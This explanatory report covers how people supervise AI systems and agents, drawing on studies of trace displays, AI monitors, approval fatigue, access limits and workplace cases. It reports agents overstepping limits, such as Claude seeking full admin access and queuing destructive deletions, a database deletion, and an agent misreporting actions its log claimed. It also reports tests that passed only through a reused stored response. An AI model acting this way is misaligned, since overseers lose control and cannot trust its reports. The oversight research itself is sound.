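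In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser had only two new items. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the log showed an intended action that had not happened.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

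The second study tested three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. The *citation* display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked those the agent had apparently met, and listed the assumptions it had made. For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests. For each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

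| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but it took them longest and they went back to the full trace more often. One said the context was "torn apart". The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants liked the full trace least on average but rated it the most helpful for checking.

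For the third study, the researchers built a new screen around the specification. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, which the researchers had highlighted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

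| | Ordinary trace | New screen | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new screen seemed to help people catch errors faster, though the interval for this estimate includes the possibility of no effect. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of errors with each screen, 13 of the 24 wrong answers. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new screen only because participants rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

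When participants missed an error, they were also more confident with the new screen. This result is uncertain too, because it rests on 11 missed errors with each screen and the interval almost reaches zero. A plausible cause is that the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded that the agent had met it, even if that was untrue. A green tick therefore repeated the agent's claim but looked like an independent check.

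### Why a sensible process misleads

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The process usually was reasonable. To compare aquarium tickets, for example, almost anyone would visit the website, find the prices, multiply and subtract. The agent followed these steps but guessed one of the prices, and people can't see that error in a display that shows only the steps.

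A sensible plan can be weak evidence that an AI's answer is right. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. Its plan looks sensible in all 80 of those and in 18 of the 20 it gets wrong. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise a person's estimate that the answer is right from 80% to only 82% (80/98).

Now suppose the person opens the page the agent relied on and looks for the figure it used. They find it in 76 of the 80 right cases and in two of the 20 wrong ones. If they find the figure, the probability that the answer is right is 76/78, or 97%. This check is far more informative because its result is usually different when the answer is wrong.

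A strange plan, however, is a good reason for suspicion. In the example, both tasks with a strange plan went wrong. One participant in the second study caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. Reading the process is therefore a reasonable way to look for missing steps, but it does little to confirm that the agent carried out the steps it lists.

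Evidence on the screen can mislead in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They also had trouble judging whether the agent had searched widely enough, because a trace shows the pages the agent visited but not the better ones it missed.

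### Taking part in the work

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. They first watched eight people use an agent that worked through a spreadsheet task one step at a time. Participants liked the steps but were often unsure what to question, and all wanted a "second pair of eyes". Five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how that would affect later ones.

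The researchers then built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel. PISTA starts by listing the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the cells. The user can also ask a question, correct that step alone, or branch off to compare two versions.

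Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. They completed about the same share of the work with each (53% with PISTA, 50% without). Sessions with PISTA turned up slightly more problems (2.12 against 1.75), but this count includes problems that the software pointed out.

The clearer gain was in understanding. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, participants gave an average of 4.4 details, such as steps, formulas and reasons, with PISTA and 2.9 without it. Better understanding matters to people who will have to answer for the spreadsheet later, even if the spreadsheet is no more accurate.

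Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Another went ahead because the steps matched what they wanted to do, and similar reasoning misled people about Magentic-UI. Only six of the sixteen used the feature that shows the formulas, the most direct way to check a step.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires participation, but their experiment doesn't establish this. It compared participation with an ordinary agent that gave people only a summary, not with a good tool for reviewing finished work. Participation also takes time. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and people who have to approve many steps may start approving them without checking them.

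### Faster searching and AI monitors

Designers can also make a trace easier to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and results, shows how long each part took, and lets users preview the files it produced. Eight people used this screen and an existing one to answer questions about long traces, such as where the agent had spent its time. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. However, the researchers wrote the questions and gave participants guidance on where to look, whereas a supervisor has to decide what to ask. The study also did not test whether people could judge the quality of the agent's work.

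An AI monitor can suggest some of those questions. Sun and colleagues built a test called AgentMonBench, which measures whether AI models can pick out the decisions in an agent's work that a user should verify. For one part, the researchers changed how programs behaved without making the existing tests fail. For example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers also accepted similar ones. Another part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

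The researchers also developed a method that organises a session's record before the monitor reads it. It groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps links to the original entries. In the real sessions, all eight models tested found relevant evidence more often with this method than with the raw record, but the best two still found it in only 61% of sessions. Long records were hard for the models as well as for people. With the raw record, three of the models found relevant evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions but 42% of the longest. The method raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

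The researchers also tried the method in five research tasks based on real problems. In one, an agent's tests of its connection to an online service had passed only because it had reused a stored response. The monitor found no live request in the records and reported to the user that the connection remained unverified. In another, the agent had declared a new method better than the old one after allowing the new one more searching. These catches are useful, but five chosen cases cannot establish how often a monitor would miss such problems or raise false alarms. The researchers did not compare how well people supervise with and without the monitor. A list of flagged decisions might also reassure people about everything not on it, as the green ticks may have done.

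### Knowing what would count as wrong

The displays differ in which parts of the work they take over.

| Display | What it spares the supervisor | What the supervisor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological display | Remembering how the quantities relate, and calculating | Find the cause, and notice faults that break no known constraint |
| Agent's summary | Reading the log | Find out what the summary omits and whether it is true |
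| Flowchart | Piecing together the order of the steps | Check that the agent carried out each step |
| Requirements and assumptions | Keeping the requirements in mind, and searching for evidence | Judge whether the list is complete and the ticks are true |
| PISTA | Reconstructing earlier decisions from the finished spreadsheet | Judge each decision, and stay attentive |
| AgentGUI | Searching the trace | Decide what to look for, and judge it |
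| AI monitor | Searching for doubtful decisions | Judge those it flags, and look for those it misses |

Most of these displays reduce how much a supervisor has to search for and remember, which leaves more time for checking. But with any of them, the supervisor still needs to know what a wrong result would look like. Someone who has never bought an annual pass may not think to ask about discounts for residents, however well the screen is organised.

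It therefore makes sense for supervisors to write down what a correct result must satisfy before they look at the agent's work, so that its plan doesn't influence them. They can then compare their list with the one on the screen. None of the three agent studies tested this, and the supervisors' list could still miss requirements, because people sometimes learn what they want only by seeing what is available. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. The right one depended on when the family meant to go, which someone would have had to tell the agent.

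## How do workers make sense of opaque systems on the job?

In most of the experiments described so far, one person judged an AI system's output using evidence that researchers had chosen. At work, people can also consult colleagues and records that the system never used, and they have other cases waiting. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that organisational pressure, limited time and scarce resources shape people's decisions, and that researchers have to spend time in the workplace to see this.

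### Radiologists and three unexplained tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Three departments each used a different AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for the bone age of children who were growing slowly. None of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

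Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. They were looking for nodules, small white spots on a CT scan that may be cancer but look like hundreds of normal spots. When the tool circled a spot they hadn't noted, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared earlier scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. Scrolling could show that the tool had wrongly circled a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

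Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation". The radiologists never learned why the tool had circled a spot. They treated the circle as a reason to doubt their own reading, then settled the doubt with evidence from the scans. The radiologists already had too much to do, and this took extra time, which the researchers describe but did not measure. One radiologist called it "worth the extra time". When the tool failed one afternoon, another radiologist messaged and phoned a technician, put the case aside to wait, and reluctantly finished the report without the tool.

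The breast radiologists each read images from over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. They usually glanced at the areas the tool had marked and dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. At three minutes each, reading images from 100 patients takes five hours. If the tool disagreed with the radiologist about 70 of them, spending one more minute on each disagreement would add more than an hour.

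The radiologists also ignored the tool when it marked nothing in an area that worried them, because they did not feel able to cancel a biopsy for that reason. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. Paying attention to the tool might have spared some patients further tests, but nobody could tell without following their health for years.

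The bone-age radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that had one picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than the textbook allowed, and its answer differed from theirs in about two-thirds of cases. When this happened, the radiologists could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. The tool's method could have produced a saliency map of the X-ray, but the hospital had not implemented this feature.

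Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to interrogate a tool when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other evidence to consult. The breast radiologists had plenty of evidence but little time, and the bone-age radiologists had little evidence. However, the three departments differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that people who don't interrogate a tool may accept its results blindly, but in nearly all the cases they describe, radiologists ignored the results. Those radiologists relied too little on the tool if it was often right, but ignoring it was a sensible use of their time if it was mostly wrong.

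The tools have since improved. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, which makes it riskier to dismiss a result without looking. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar propose clearly dividing the work between radiologists and AI. Radiologists would then have fewer disagreements with the AI to resolve, but someone would still have to check the AI's share of the work.

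### Go-betweens in the Dutch police

Some employers give the work of interpreting a system to specialists. Organisational researchers call them *knowledge brokers*, people who carry knowledge between groups that don't share it. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) studied one such group, intelligence officers in the Dutch police, from October 2016 to April 2019. One of the researchers observed the officers at a city police station for 565 hours, sometimes doing their work herself, and carried out 33 interviews.

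The police had a system that predicted where and when burglaries and other common crimes were likely, and showed the predictions as coloured squares on a map. The managers who scheduled patrols rarely looked at the map and relied instead on the intelligence officers, office staff who until then had mostly searched databases on request.

At first the intelligence officers passed every prediction on to the managers. Each week they made 168 selections from a menu, one for each combination of time slot and crime type, and copied the predictions into a document. The managers found the list too long, and it gave no causes.

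The intelligence officers then tried to find out what the predictions were based on. One explained that if a prediction was based on past burglaries, patrols might prevent another, but if it was based on the area's wealth, warning residents to improve their locks would be better. The data scientists who had built the system supplied a list of its variables but did not say which ones had produced a given prediction.

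The intelligence officers searched the police records for clues. They noticed that the system often predicted burglaries in the morning. A resident who comes home to a broken window may know only that the burglary happened between 8:00 and 18:00, and the officers concluded that the system counted it as happening at 8:00. The data scientists rejected their suggestion for a better method. The intelligence officers also printed out predictions and asked police officers who knew the neighbourhoods about locks, lighting and parking. The intelligence officers then cut the list of predictions to five time slots and two places, and added details about the housing and possible suspects. The managers found this much more useful and gave them a regular slot in management meetings.

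The intelligence officers eventually stopped using most of the predictions and relied on a simpler Excel tool that showed patterns in past crimes. They trusted it because they could see how it worked. Their advice now fitted on one slide and cited no source. The managers usually followed it without knowing it no longer came from the algorithm, and the data scientists still believed the officers were interpreting the system's predictions.

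The intelligence officers had learned to question a prediction, find the local facts that bore on it, and turn the result into advice that managers could use. But they had also made the process opaque in a new way, because the managers couldn't tell a prediction from an officer's own judgement. If patrols went to the wrong streets, nobody outside the department would have known whether to correct the system or the officer. Employers can reduce this risk by having go-betweens record when and why they change or replace a system's output.

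The police system used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The software could therefore have shown how much each of its 47 predictive variables contributed to a prediction, though not why burglars chose a particular street. Waardenburg and colleagues conclude that the officers faced a barrier to understanding that they could not cross, which seems too strong for this system. The opacity also came from how the police organised the work. The data scientists were in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

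At the Dutch station, office staff who had once only answered requests now influenced where the patrols went. This change may be part of a wider shift in public services that Fest (2023) describes, from staff who apply policy face to face with citizens to data professionals who design and manage information systems.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff called screeners decide which reports of possible child neglect or maltreatment to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used a risk model to help them decide. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. In the version studied, screeners saw a score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicted removal reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval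 to dismiss the report.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, usually only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They used records of 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and did not observe the screeners.

| What the screener saw | Accuracy of the score | Share investigated |
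|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| A report that needed approval to dismiss | All such reports | 66% |
| A report that needed approval to dismiss | Should not have needed approval | 57% |

When a score was too low, screeners often investigated anyway. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The highest band was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate reports with inflated scores, and even there they investigated more than half of the reports the system had wrongly marked as needing approval to dismiss. The fault may have led to some unnecessary investigations.

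A score was "too low" if it was lower than the model should have calculated, which does not necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. But the investigations give some independent evidence that these scores were wrong in that sense too. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

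Besides seeing the score, the screeners had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which held the correct family history even when the model had miscalculated it. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

The tool gave no reasons for a score and did not show the data behind it. Part of the fault was that database searches wrongly returned zeros. If the screen had displayed those zeros, a screener who knew a family's history might have spotted the problem. But screeners might also have trusted the displayed data and stopped opening the records. They seem to have corrected many individual cases without finding the common cause. Each screener saw one odd score at a time, so someone who collected overrides from the whole team would have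 had a better chance of seeing a pattern.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied screening work through contextual inquiry, watching and questioning workers on the job. According to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a second-hand account by the technology company CAI, workers whom the county had told little about the scores developed their own theories of how the model worked and sometimes tried to reverse-engineer it together. Comparing cases with colleagues gives each worker more examples to learn from, but it can also spread a mistaken theory through the office.

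Screeners also weighed some facts differently from the model. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one screener dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the family's current situation. An old sentence might still help to predict what a court will do over the next two years, but the screener was asking whether the child needed help now, which even an accurate score might not show.

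### Assistant, arbiter or manager

The screeners could at least overrule the score, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) compares jobs in which workers had different amounts of authority over an AI system. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at the worker's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and participants also demonstrated the systems they used. The interviews were done by 2024, when the researchers published a design exercise from the same sessions, so they cover systems such as automated loan approval and staff scheduling, not the latest AI agents.

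| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What the worker needs an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker | Their own decision | Checking the AI's advice |
| Arbiter (finance) | The AI | The AI's decision, to the customer | Telling the customer what happened and what to change |
| Manager (management) | The AI sets the expected course | Any departure from that course | Challenging patterns in how it assigns work |

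The healthcare workers faced much the same situation as the radiologists in the hospital study. One doctor wanted the software to flag when a poor scan, or one unlike its training data, might make it unreliable. The same doctor complained that everyone saw the same screen, even though experts wanted a brief signal they could check quickly and trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from.

The finance workers had the expertise to recognise a doubtful decision by the AI system but no effective way to correct it, and they still had to answer for the outcome. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". One banker said of customers refused a loan, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer could not explain why the system had approved one of two friends in similar circumstances and refused the other. Two branch managers knew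 of bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to add this information.

The staff in the third group could go against the AI's output, but they had to justify it. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." In a chain store, a crew member wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. An explanation of one day's assignment would not have shown whether the system was fair, because fairness depends on the pattern over many days. The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues. Workers used to negotiate exceptions and learn how things were done through those conversations.

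These roles are useful for describing a job, but the study can't show that they caused the differences in workers' needs. Each role was studied almost entirely in one sector, so the differences may reflect medicine or banking as much as the AI's role. A single system can also have more than one role. The child-welfare score was closer to an assistant when a screener could freely disregard it, and closer to a manager when dismissing a report required approval. An insurer may describe its fraud score as advice, but a claims handler who has to write to a manager every time they overrule it will probably treat it as an instruction.

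Research on other jobs points to similar problems. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheon and Erickson of warehouse workers, who played "work games" that undermined the system's performance measures while appearing to comply. A manager who saw only those measures would misjudge the work. Lee and colleagues also cite Özdemir and others (2026), who found that frontline supervisors took the blame for algorithmic decisions they couldn't fully understand or contest. So even supervisors may not have the authority to correct the system. Software developers who supervise AI agents have more control over the work, but they also have more steps to check.

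### Did decisions improve?

Watching people work is a good way to discover things that experiments can miss. An experiment that recorded only whether people followed the AI's advice could have missed that the advice itself had changed in the Dutch police station. A test with one generous time limit would not have shown why radiologists in the same hospital treated unexplained results so differently. But observation seldom shows whether workers' decisions were right. The lung radiologists, for example, felt more certain after probing the tool, but the researchers had no long-term health records to check their diagnoses against.

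Good results at a workplace don't show how much an AI system contributed to them. While the intelligence officers were still interpreting the predictions, burglaries in their area fell by 47% in a year and the station won an award. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. But burglars might have moved on to cybercrime, and nobody could measure the algorithm's effect without comparable areas that lacked the system.

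In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse used the introduction of the child-welfare tool to estimate its effects. The tool reduced the differences between Black and White children, both in which reports the county investigated and in how often children were removed from home. An analysis of errors in both directions suggested that both groups were better off. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found no significant change in racial disparities, but their data covered less than a year and a half after the tool's introduction.

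GroupLens credits the screeners with reducing racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. This finding and Rittenhouse's can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. GroupLens compares the screeners' decisions with the outcomes if they had followed the scores, whereas Rittenhouse compares decisions made with and without the tool. Screeners could therefore have made fairer decisions than the tool alone and than they made before they had it.

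Workers' own impressions can't replace this kind of comparison. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* describes gaps between the perceived and actual effects of such models, though the county uses one and has an interest in defending it. An insurer can check its claims handlers' decisions by investigating a random sample of claims. It also needs someone to sit with the handlers as they work, because the results won't show that the best of them phone the garage before they look at the score.

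## What does supervising AI agents add to the job?

A fraud score has no effect until a claims handler acts on it, whereas an AI agent could read a claim, refuse it, email the customer and start on the next claim within a minute. A handler supervising such an agent still has to know what an honest claim looks like, but also has to decide what the agent may do, notice when to stop it, and know how to undo its mistakes.

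AI agents can make mistakes that can't be undone. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, but it can't unsend the email refusing it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for permission only after it has done something irreversible. Agents also work unattended, so a mistake may affect an hour of later steps before anyone sees it. Because the agents do the work, one person can run several at once.

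Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common irreversible actions are. The company examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models, and classed 0.8%, or one in 125, as irreversible, though these were probably not evenly spread. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

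### Four kinds of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result, but they put much more effort into some of these than others.

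To set limits on an agent, supervisors need to be able to anticipate how it could fail. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept improving a file of standing instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Others accepted the default settings. One had little say because another team had set up the agent.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent decide what to build and how to build it before the agent starts. The developer has to spell out what is obvious to people but not to the agent, and divide the work into pieces small enough to check. One developer gave the example of a plan for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for only that route, while a good programmer would see that the code also needs a setting for the length of the break. A brief, general request is easier to write, but the same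 developer said that "if you provide a high level plan, you get high level code."

Someone watching an agent live must recognise that it has gone off course in time to stop it. The developers rarely watched this way. They glanced at the agent's stated reasons, or took an unusually long run as a warning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't reliably get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

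The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, which meant reading and testing code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time understanding the code" to make a change as small as a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope.

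| Shortcut | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the work | The agent did what it planned | The agent changed course midway |
| Treating passed tests as proof | The tests cover everything that matters | The error is in something nobody tested |
| Skimming the code, summary or stated reasons | Serious errors look odd | The error looks ordinary |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows the subject | The developer can't tell that it doesn't |

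The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed their tests, and most were not repaired. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That may be true, but writing and reviewing the tests would then be the difficult part of the job.

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is a useful check if the agents make mistakes independently. If each is wrong on one task in ten, both would be wrong on only one in a hundred. But agents trained on similar material may share a misunderstanding, and a vague request can mislead both.

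Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. This seems right as long as the shortcut suits the risk. One developer let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations, while another approved every line of code meant for a larger system. The more worrying case is the developer who released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

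### Approving every step

Many agents ask for permission before they act. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how this can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. In an experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment where one request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

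Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have added very little.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the figure for people at work may be higher than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall during sessions, because the stakes were equally low throughout, but testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, and its announcement did not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test.

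Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People seem to give more thought to some approval requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than from mistakes by the agent. Still, a plan is a decision about what the user wants, and plans come up far less often than requests to run a command. Supervisors with limited attention would probably do better to focus on plans and the few actions that could do lasting damage.

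In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Someone therefore has to recognise which changes are high-stakes.

### Access rights and backups

A database deletion at the company PocketOS in April 2026 showed how much can depend on decisions made before an agent starts work. A person who approves commands can prevent such a deletion only by noticing the destructive command before approving it. Backups and limits on the agent's access protect the data even if that person misses the command.

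Access rights determine what an agent can do, whatever commands it issues. An agent that drafts letters to insurance customers needs to read claims but not delete them. If its account lacks permission to delete, a mistaken delete command fails. A written instruction not to delete anything is weaker, because the agent may misread it or lose track of it during a long task.

Agents can also seek more access than their task requires. Anthropic reports that when one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode's classifier blocked both, but Anthropic selected these examples, so they can't show how often the classifier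 misses such actions.

A backup limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. If an insurer copies its claims database every midnight and an agent deletes the original at 5 p.m., the insurer loses 17 hours of changes. If the agent's account can also delete the copies, the insurer may lose the whole database. Backups therefore need separate access rights, and someone should practise restoring from them before an emergency.

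Payments and emails cannot be undone with a backup, but delaying them can serve a similar purpose. An insurer could hold its AI agent's refusal letters for two hours to give a claims handler time to withdraw a batch that looked wrong.

Supervisors can do all of this without understanding how the model reasons, but they need to know what the agent can access. The person using it may not know this if another team set it up. A claims handler in that position should at least find out whether the agent can send money or delete records, and whom to call if it does.

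### Several agents, one person

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and a person then needs four minutes to check the result. One person can keep three such agents busy, with two minutes to spare in each 14-minute round. A fourth agent would bring the checking to 16 minutes a round, so finished work would start to pile up. Someone running eight agents without a backlog would have less than a minute and a half for each check.

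*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded with "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

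*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but also says the figure comes from summaries of chats. Chats would more naturally show a share of the work people do with Claude than of their whole day, so the increase is easier to interpret than the 22% itself.

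In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to the Korean summary. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that they do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent may cost very little, whereas a supervisor who hurries to keep it busy may approve something expensive.

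The Korean summary also reports that staff deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is mildly reassuring, but people reverse only the mistakes they have noticed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

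Checking also takes time in ordinary offices. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mostly on a computer. They estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week managing AI, or 37% of their total time on it. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks this down into 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 supervising output, 1.7 fixing mistakes and the rest on other tasks, so only about four hours went to checking and repair.

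Fixing mistakes seemed to be the most tiring part. Workers were 40% more likely to report feeling worn out by AI for every additional 10% of their AI time they spent fixing mistakes. This is a correlation, and people who were already tired may have found more to fix or felt that it took longer.

Glean sells software that connects AI tools to a company's information, so its product addresses the largest item in its own breakdown. The figures are workers' estimates from December 2025 and January 2026, and they cover every use of AI, including simple chatbots. They are good enough to show that many people find tending AI takes up a substantial part of the week, but an employer couldn't use them to decide how many minutes to allow for checking an agent's work.

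When time runs short, checking AI output may be the first task people drop. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied participants in hackathons, events where teams build software against a deadline. Even those who regularly checked AI output couldn't always do so, because checking competed with building, debugging and presenting. They also couldn't reliably judge output in fields they didn't understand, so more time would not have solved everything.

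### What knowing the subject adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude also rated each user's knowledge of the task. By this measure, an accountant who knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow is an expert, even if they have never used Python.

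The table compares sessions, adjusting for factors such as the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. *Verified success* means Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passed tests.

| | Novice | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
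| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

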